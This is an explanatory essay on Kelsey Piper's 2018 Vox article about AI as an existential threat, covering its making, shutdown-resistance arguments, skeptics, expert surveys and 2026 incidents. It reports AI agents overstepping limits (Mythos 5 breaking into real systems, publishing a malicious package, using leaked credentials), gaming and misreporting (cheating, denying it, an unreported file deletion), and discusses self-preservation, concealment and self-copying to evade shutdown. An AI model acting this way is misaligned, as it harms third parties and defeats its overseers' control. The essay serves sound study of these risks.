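# Kelsey Piper's 2018 Vox article on AI as a threat to humanity, and its skeptics

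## The article and how it was made

*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* is an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, published by the American news site Vox on December 21, 2018. Piper uses nine questions and answers to explain to general readers why some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe for humanity, and why others doubt it. Specialists call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of our chance of a good future.

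The worry was much older than the article. Alan Turing had written in the early days of computing that machines might one day take control, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case at book length in 2014. Piper opens with alarming remarks from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whose names she expected her readers to know. She then imagines the reader's reaction ("Wait, what?") and turns to the research behind the alarm. On the day of publication, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at UC Berkeley, posted a notice headed "CHAI Influences Vox Article" and noted that Piper had quoted Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell (CHAI, 2018).

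### Piper and Future Perfect

Piper was new to journalism. She had joined Vox that October from Triplebyte, a recruiting company for software engineers, where she led the writing team, and for years she had kept a blog called The Unit of Caring. As a student she ran the effective altruism group at Stanford. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, the ways of doing the most good, and AI risk was already one of its known concerns. Most of what is on record about her route to Vox, and about the making of the article, comes from a podcast interview of February 2019, Wiblin and Harris's *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*. They made it for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that belongs to the same movement. Piper told them that she took the job "for EA reasons", as one of the best ways she could see to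 improve the world. (She has since left Vox. By April 2026 she was a staff writer at The Argument, according to the notes to a podcast episode called *Kelsey Piper on Whether AI Will Kill Us All* (2026).)

Future Perfect, the Vox section that hired Piper, opened on October 15, 2018. Vox co-founder Ezra Klein and the reporter Dylan Matthews founded it. In a talk a year later, *Future Perfect — a year of coverage*, Piper traced the idea to an argument they used to have at the Washington Post while covering Senate procedure. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria. Piper said Future Perfect would assume its audience cared about the most important questions in the world, just as sports reporters assume theirs cares about sports. It covered global health, factory farming, scientific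 method and threats to humanity, with some philanthropy and politics.

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the first year. Its grant covered a few new writers, an editor, a social media manager, and Matthews's full-time move from politics to the new section. Piper said the foundation gave very little editorial direction. She told Wiblin and Harris that the money was a grant for the year, not a fee per article, and that it carried no page-view requirements. Many other departments at Vox had traffic targets, so their absence mattered for a 5,000-word explainer. The foundation did not renew the grant. Piper said in her talk that it was not especially unhappy, that the project had been a stretch outside its normal giving, and that other funders, whom she could not yet name, were taking over. All of this is Piper's own account, given to audiences who wished the project well.

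The section's relationship to effective altruism is harder to define. Piper said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists who were doing the work because they thought it could do a lot of good, but she also said that "Future Perfect is not an EA project". The section's name deliberately leaves out the movement so that the section's mistakes would not be seen as the movement's, and so that its writers could report critically on the movement if they had to. She thought Vox would probably refuse money directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism or from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, because readers, and possibly the writers themselves, would then be less sure that the writers could report freely.

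Those are sensible precautions about money, but they do less to address recruitment, which seems the likelier source of any slant. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that if another newspaper set up an AI desk without hiring people with a background in effective altruism, she was not sure she would expect it "to do anything good". So the people who chose this topic and wrote about it already believed that it mattered. The article makes one related disclosure, in the answer to the sixth question, where Piper says she donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the technical problem of making AI safe. The disclosure is clear and proper, but it comes late, two questions after she introduces MIRI and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as part of the history of the idea. The body of the article does not mention effective altruism.

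### Writing for an intelligent outsider

On most days at Vox, Piper sent her editor about three ideas, started on the one he liked best, and tried to file before going home. Vox published around four of her pieces a week. She had already written once about the threat from AI at something like that pace, in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, which appeared on November 2, 2018. But she had several weeks to write the December article, and she and her colleagues spent several more revising it. Future Perfect was less than ten weeks old when the article came out, so she must have been working on it for much of that time.

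Her editor, whom she does not name in the interview, began by writing down about ten questions that a smart person might ask after hearing only that effective altruists worry about AI. Piper remembered three of them: couldn't we turn the AI off, can AI really get that smart, and what would it even do? They appear in the published article as questions five, two and three. The method suited Vox, which advised new writers during training to assume that readers are smart but know nothing about the topic. Piper said it also made the piece much easier to write, because she only had to answer reasonable questions from a reasonable person.

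Piper had to choose which case about AI risk to make, since several were in circulation. The objection she heard most was that AI risk was a story Silicon Valley told about its own importance. She thought this was inaccurate, so the article relies on university researchers and the first generation of computer scientists, and includes little from start-up founders after the opening lines.

While writing, Piper also changed how she viewed existing arguments about biased algorithms and about systems whose workings nobody could inspect. She had tended to see those arguments as a distraction from the larger danger, but she came to treat them as part of the same problem. A parole-advising program that treats black and white prisoners differently is more serious than a game-playing program that hacks its own score, but in both cases a learning system has done something its makers did not want. She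 reasoned that making such systems much more powerful would scale up their failures too.

This let her avoid resting the case on a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Piper herself thought a hard takeoff "quite likely", but she knew that many readers would find the argument for it complicated or sketchy. She did not want readers who rejected it to conclude that they had nothing to worry about.

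Wiblin also raised a worry common among people who work on AI risk, that publicity about the power of AI might set off a race to build it. Piper answered that she tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible" and to stress systems that fail everybody, including their creators. The article only partly does this. Piper also describes a scenario in which a machine releases a biological superweapon, and writes that success could bring decades or centuries of innovation all at once.

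### The nine questions

Piper begins by explaining what AI is and distinguishing narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI performs well in one defined field, such as chess or translation. General AI, or AGI, can match or surpass people across many fields, though Piper's own definition requires surpassing them. Nobody had built general AI in 2018, but she argues that narrow AI was getting less narrow. Researchers had once written separate rules by hand for each task, such as detecting edges in a picture, but by then a single approach to learning could handle vision, language and video games. To connect the present to the future, she credits Campbell with the point that today's problems come from a gap between the instructions people give a system and the result they want. Researchers use the term alignment for closing that gap, so that an AI system pursues what people actually want.

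Piper writes that a computer can be as smart as a person, though the systems of 2018 were nowhere near it. A shortage of computing power had held the field back for most of its history, but computing power was getting cheaper by an estimated factor of ten every ten years. She also raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.

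The third answer, on how AI could wipe us out, is the longest and contains most of the article's argument. In the danger she describes, a capable system pursues a badly chosen goal and harms the people in its way, without any malice. She supports this with examples of real programs that earned high scores in unwanted ways, and with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and resist being turned off.

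Piper then turns to the history. She says scientists worried about AI from the start, and she traces the concern from Turing and his colleague I.J. Good to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. She also discusses the skeptics most fully here, including Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Yann LeCun of Facebook. She suggests that the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

Piper considers switching the machine off, but argues that a clever enough system would anticipate this. It might hide its intentions or copy itself across the internet. She then turns to politics, arguing that even if careful developers take every precaution, the least careful one could still endanger everyone.

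Piper wrote that people were doing very little about the risk in 2018. She cites an estimate that around 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, and a review which found that public policy on general AI could be said not to exist. She names four organizations with relevant research: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. Many more people worked on present-day problems such as bias, and she acknowledges that some of their results might help. She compares the imbalance to a world in which nearly all climate researchers manage current droughts and fires, while a tiny team thinks about the future.

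The seventh question compares AI with climate change. Piper says that we can forecast climate change much more confidently and know much better which policies would help, and that it could kill hundreds of millions of people. She nonetheless reports that most AI experts think AI is the larger extinction risk. The reason she gives is that analysts of existential risk think climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, but those analysts are a different group from the AI experts in her claim.

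Piper argues that AI could be benevolent, but not by default. A very intelligent machine would understand that humans value love and happiness, but understanding those values would not make it hold them. It would keep pursuing whatever goals its training had given it. Good values therefore have to come from the design, which makes them "a very hard engineering problem".

Piper's last question is how worried we should be. She doesn't give a number or much of a verdict. She compares building advanced AI to launching a rocket, which has to go right the first time, and concludes that whether or not humanity should be afraid, "we should definitely be doing our homework".

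Piper's article opens with the end of the human race, but its conclusion is modest. A reader who thinks catastrophe is improbable can still accept it if they grant that general AI is possible, that nobody knows when it will come, and that the safety problem is hard enough that work on it needs to start early. However, the conclusion is too modest to indicate how much research would be enough or what that research should displace.

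### Versions of the text

Piper told Wiblin and Harris that the article was more than 5,000 words long. She said she could have had 8,000 but did not think the extra words would add understanding.

The article has two versions, which differ in their most important sentence. In the December 2018 version, Piper writes that prominent figures at Oxford and Berkeley, and many AI researchers, believe that carelessly deployed AI "could end all life on earth". In the revised version, they believe that it "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". It is not known exactly when Vox made this change, but the introduction's last sentence also changed. In December, Piper promised there to explain how AI might pose a "catastrophic threat", which became "catastrophic danger" in the revised version. ArtsJournal's *Should You Be Afraid Of AI?* (2019), an entry in a daily digest of culture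 news, quotes the revised wording and dates the Vox story to May 8, 2019, so Vox had revised the introduction by then. Vox may well have changed the more important sentence at the same time, though ArtsJournal does not quote it. The article's web address kept the original date, as the link in the EA Handbook (2020) shows, so readers can find either date for what looks like the same text.

The change was an improvement. Nothing in the body of the article supports the claim that all life would end. Even the machine with the superweapon kills only people. The second wording is closer to what existential risk means, and it includes futures where humans survive but have lost any say in what happens next.

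## Why a machine pursuing a goal might be dangerous, and why not just switch it off

Piper's main argument is that a learning system pursues whatever goal its training gave it, that this goal is rarely quite what people wanted, and that the more capable the system is, the more harm the difference can cause. To show how a system could do harm without malice, Piper borrows Stephen Hawking's example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill.

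### Getting the score without doing the job

The first two steps have the best support, because researchers had already watched them happen. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had compiled a list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system meets its designers' literal goal in a way they did not want. In one case, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and scored them on how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures instead grew into tall poles and flipped over. A program playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge found a bug that made a key reappear, and used it to run up its score. In another game, the platforms began to blink and the program collected almost a million points, and the researchers could not work out why.

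Biased software, which Piper treats as part of the same problem, is a fair example of the gap between what people ask for and what they want. A program that predicts which convicted people will reoffend learns from the records of a justice system biased against black and poor people, so its predictions will probably carry the same bias. Its designers want to know who will commit another crime, but the records can only show whom the system caught. A more accurate program would not help, because it would copy the bias more faithfully. The example does not support the later claims about machines that resist us, because the program makes no plans.

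For the third step, Piper has to rely on a hypothetical. Suppose a very capable system is trying to estimate some number with high confidence. More computing power would increase its confidence, but people are using most of the world's computers for other things. So it releases a biological superweapon, takes over the computers and finishes the calculation. The story explains the worry well, but it is weak evidence because it requires a goal with no upper limit, no competing instruction to leave people alone, the ability to make the weapon, and nobody noticing in time. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether those conditions would ever occur together.

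### The chess player that stays switched on

Piper relies on Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" to get from strange scores to machines that resist people. She dates the paper to 2009, but he presented it at a conference in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of that presentation, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Omohundro then asks what such a system would do if it were a chess-playing robot and powerful enough.

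In Piper's retelling, the chess program takes an opponent's piece because that makes a win more likely. If it sees a way to evaluate moves faster, it will use that for the same reason. If it can get more computing power, it will consider more moves. If it detects someone trying to turn off its computer mid-game and can prevent it, it will. It will do this even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because it can't play chess when it is off.

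Almost any other goal could replace chess here. Researchers now use the term instrumental convergence for the claim that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, adds that a chess-playing machine should also resist any change to its goal, since a changed goal would mean less chess. He allows for a few odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

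In the 2008 talk, Omohundro also connects this argument to specification gaming. If the robot's goal is to raise the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly. His remedy is to define the goal by what we want to happen in the world, which is correct, but the whole difficulty is in writing that definition.

One reply to Piper appeared three days after her article, on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves, so more computing power would help it search them better but would never lead it to consider attacking someone trying to switch it off. This is right for an ordinary chess program. But the post concedes that a program with a wider range of actions, such as a military drone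 that has learned chess, might well find the tactics Omohundro fears. That concession matters more than the objection, because by 2026 AI agents could run commands on a computer and, in some cases, reach the open internet.

The post does expose a weak point in Piper's article, though. She writes that goal-driven systems will work to preserve themselves and accumulate resources, and that "they already do that", in the form of glitches in games. But the game-playing programs found unwanted ways to score inside the game, which is evidence for specification gaming, not for self-preservation or resource accumulation. In 2018, instrumental convergence was supported only by reasoning.

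### LeCun and Zador against Russell

Yann LeCun, the Facebook scientist whom Piper had quoted as a skeptic, made his case at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as primates. Evolution gave even the simplest organisms a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no such instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. To LeCun and Zador, this suggests that testosterone has more to do with dominance than intelligence does.

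Even if all of that is true, Omohundro's chess player would still resist shutdown. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, made this point when LeCun posted the essay on Facebook. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A human nearby has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the human first. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no fear, pride or survival instinct.

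So the premise that LeCun and Zador dispute in their essay isn't part of the argument. They also accept one of the argument's actual premises, since they describe intelligence as a means of pursuing goals.

LeCun's replies on Facebook were better than the essay. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. He thought sub-goals such as staying on influence behavior much less than built-in objectives do. Above all, he thought designers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards and no way of correcting it. Zador added that attacking people is a risky way to protect an off switch, so probably not the best one. They mainly dispute the premise that people will give the machine a goal dangerously different from their own wishes and then fail to correct it in time.

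Russell answered that people had already made this mistake. Facebook had set a system that reached billions of people to maximize clicks, which was the wrong objective. LeCun argued that the same case supported his side, because the company had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem while Russell, given the stakes, was not.

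Russell is right about the mathematics, but his result concerns the best possible plan. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces a system that finds and follows such a plan. LeCun is confident that people can correct a machine's objective, but Facebook's engineers could change their software's objective because it had no means of stopping them, and the dispute is about machines that might have such means.

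### Three answers to "just switch it off"

Piper first answers that a system could conceal its intentions and abilities, so people would not know when to switch it off. If it expected us to switch it off when it made us nervous, it would respond to questions about its intentions with the reply least likely to get it shut down. It might even pretend to be less capable than it was, expecting researchers to respond with more time, data and computing power.

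Her second answer is that a system with internet access could copy itself by emailing itself elsewhere or breaking into other machines. Developers have good reasons to allow that access, since the internet is a rich source of training data and a system needs it to make money for them. Her third answer is that even if careful developers keep their systems offline, the least careful one may not.

Concealment and copying only make sense for a machine that already has a reason to avoid shutdown. Whether it must have one depends on how people build it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple model to study this. A robot is considering some action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is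 good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a human who knows the true value, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the human able to switch it off. The gain of 4 over acting at once comes entirely from the human blocking the bad action.

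The gain from deferring disappears if the robot becomes certain that the action is worth +10. Acting and deferring are then both worth 10, because the human has nothing to prevent. If the robot sees any chance that the human might press the switch by mistake, it now has a reason to disable the switch. Omohundro's chess player is in this position because it has no doubt that chess is what matters.

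Human error matters even when the robot is unsure. Say the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whatever the stakes. In the example, deferring is now worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. With other levels of confidence the limit moves:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Gain from deferring | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
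|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | never |

In each row, the robot does better by deferring only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot believes itself to be. Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off. They use a milder model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticizes their assumptions about error and belief as typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of error or belief.

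The game is somewhat reassuring, because it means that intelligence alone does not make a machine resist shutdown and that a machine can have a reason to accept correction. But designers cannot just make a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their model the robot learns what people want only from the human's decision. If it could learn this in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

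The game makes two further assumptions that matter for Piper's answers. The first is that the robot reports its plan honestly, which rules out concealment. The second is that the robot already aims at the human's good, which is most of what the pessimists say we do not know how to build. The game also does not cover the case where a careless developer builds a different kind of machine.

### "It will work out morality by itself"

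Piper argues that understanding human values is not the same as having them, so a machine clever enough to see that killing people is wrong might still kill them. To use her example of Google's share price, if training had given a machine that price as its goal, its knowledge of what people care about would be another fact it could use.

Omohundro's point about goals strengthens this argument. For a machine whose goal is to play chess, adopting human morality would be a mistake, because it would lead to less chess. The argument assumes that the machine has one settled goal, separate from what it learns about people. Piper doesn't consider that training might instead produce a system whose goals change along with its understanding. But nobody could count on those goals changing for the better, so she is still right in her narrower conclusion that good values have to come from how people design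 and train the system. Omohundro is less gloomy than Piper about that task. He wrote that he had seen no evidence that it was extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behavior in a more complicated form.

### What AI systems do now

Specification gaming, once seen in toy games, now occurs in ordinary office work. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on everyday tasks, and in December 2026 it published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Two Google models released within a week of each other, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes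 an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

These figures complicate Piper's third step. One of the most capable models available cheats least, so greater ability need not mean more cheating, although it does make each failure more harmful. However, a low rate on everyday tasks may not carry over to riskier ones. The British government's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises with GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorized attacks more often than the older OpenAI models did.

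There is also some evidence of concealment. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Denying that one cheated is still very different from the patient deception Piper describes.

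The most serious cases come from Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. It later found a fourth incident. In each exercise, Claude had to find a piece of secret text on a target machine and was told it had no internet access. Piper had imagined that careful developers would keep their systems offline. Anthropic meant to do so, but a configuration error left the internet open.

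In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude Mythos 5 had gone to the greatest lengths. To upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of software for the Python programming language, it needed an email address, and for that a phone number. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. This looks much like Omohundro's argument in practice, because the model's task was only to obtain a piece of text, and it sought money, accounts and access to get it.

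Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first largely accepted this explanation. After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Piper's distinction between understanding values and having them fits this behavior rather well. It also fits another case in the study, in which Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical.

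The study gives less support to her prediction about concealment. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. But Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because it would have concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

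In a simulated rerun, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer Claude models did so roughly 30 percent of the time. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to changes in training, which gives some support to LeCun's belief that such problems can be corrected.

The incidents show models using unwanted means to finish an assigned task, but they do not show a lasting wish to survive or seize power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, though reruns suggest this was partly luck. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The lack of a survival instinct counts against the Terminator scenario, but not against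 Omohundro or Russell, who never assumed one.

*Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, treats experiments in which models resisted shutdown as early signs of Omohundro's drives. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) doubts that they show a survival instinct. Resisting successfully would be much harder. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, but none in which it effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. METR judges that these agents have shown abilities well short of those needed to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

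The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown, and gaining access to real-world systems. Mythos 5 has already gained some access to such systems.

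## How soon, and do experts agree?

A machine with strong reasons to resist people could still be harmless if it lacked the ability to succeed. In 2018, many AI researchers expected machines to lack that ability for a very long time, and they thought general AI was too distant to plan for usefully.

### The distance objection

Piper's article presents the skeptics' evidence fairly. AI programs in 2018 needed huge amounts of structured data and carefully chosen settings, or they worked only in environments that avoided unsolved problems. Self-driving cars were still mediocre in good conditions, after companies had spent billions on them. Piper herself adds that nobody knew how to design a system that could enter an unfamiliar building and find a particular person's desk upstairs, or one that could read a book and retain an understanding of its concepts.

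In the Scientific American interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Oren Etzioni said he thought there must be far more to intelligence than learning from data on the scale that AlphaGo did. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had learned from 30 million positions, and a student preparing for a standardized test has nothing like that much material.

Piper's first reply is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Many methods that had seemed useless worked well once researchers could run them on bigger machines. But with prices falling tenfold every decade, a fixed budget would buy only about six times as much computing in 2026 as in 2018. AI improved as much as it did partly because companies also spent far more on it.

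Her second reply is a story she takes from Stuart Russell. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good answer to anyone certain that general AI is centuries away, but it is not evidence that general AI is close. Plenty of inventors have been just as confident that a breakthrough was near, and just as wrong. Szilard also had only an idea, and the first working reactor came nine years later.

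A better reply doesn't depend on a forecast. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), two writers who expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did still wanted research to start, because they thought making such machines safe would probably take several decades. Some early work has been useful, despite the remaining objection that it can't be if nobody knows what the machines will look like. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred, and developers later used the same method to train chatbots.

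Of the AI failures Piper listed, the one involving a book now gives the skeptics the least support, because current language models can take in a whole book and discuss its concepts. Driverless taxis also carry paying passengers in several American cities. Etzioni was right that these methods need huge amounts of data, but developers found much of it in text that people had already written.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

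Piper mentions two opposing articles from 2016. One, by Etzioni, was headed "No, experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity". In the other, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe insisted that they do. She gives little more than the headlines. The dispute was largely about a survey that included no question about threats.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a one-question poll that the main American association of AI researchers sent to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, on Etzioni's behalf. The association names fellows for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25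 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never.

Etzioni reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so these experts did not see a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had used his answer as evidence that he was not worried. They wrote that by the same logic we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also pointed out that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

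They were right about what the question could show, but their own evidence was weaker than they made it sound. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or catastrophic. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, and a bad outcome can fall far short of extinction.

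Those 29 were among 170 people who answered a larger poll. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. But 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on general AI, and people who choose to work on general AI probably expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

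In his response of November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still described his article as offering "unique data" on AI risk and did not answer the complaint that he had never asked about risk.

### What machine-learning researchers expect

By the time Piper wrote, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had published a larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of researchers, gives almost the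 same overall date, 2060.

Then the dates moved. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and compared the answers with those from 2016 and 2022:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
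| Even chance of machines better at every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of the same through human inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |

These numbers support Piper's claim that many researchers think AI could be catastrophic. They don't show that most researchers expect a catastrophe, and she doesn't claim this. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

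The exact figures deserve little trust. A machine that is better at every task should also be better at every job, since jobs consist of tasks, yet the two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. The extinction answers have a similar problem. Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, but its median estimate was higher. Different people answered the two questions, so they may each have been consistent. The form of the question about dates also affected the answers. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

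The surveys had response rates of 21 percent in 2016 and 15 percent in 2023, when respondents could receive $50. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of nonrespondents and judged the differences small. But on average the nonrespondents had 4,528 citations, compared with 2,741 for respondents, and about two and a half more years in the field. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She was invited to take part but ignored the invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her to do more work.

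AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, defends them in its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey worded its question about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and each person who finished the survey was asked two of them. The median answer to every version was 5 or 10 percent, so one badly phrased question is unlikely to have produced the result, but varying the wording can't correct for an unrepresentative group of respondents.

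Some newer polls show how much the choice of respondents matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, answering nearly the same question, had a median between 40 and 60 percent before the event. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, polled 241 language models. Their close agreement is not an independent check on the human experts, because the models learned from what people had written.

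The researchers' record on dates is mixed. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, which was too soon. They also expected AI to take almost ten years to write a history essay that would earn high grades in high school, but chatbots could do this by 2023.

Forecasters still expect general AI to take decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. Respondents considered an AI system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected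 that agreement in 2050. Including the 20 percent chance of no such agreement before 2100 moves the date with even odds somewhat later, perhaps to the late 2050s. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The same panel expected AI to complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

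### AI that builds better AI

All these dates could be wrong if AI speeds up its own development. Piper asks readers to imagine a machine that is worse than people at everything except engineering AI systems. It builds a better AI engineer, which builds a better one still, and soon the resulting system has abilities far beyond what anyone expected. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and I.J. Good described it in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion".

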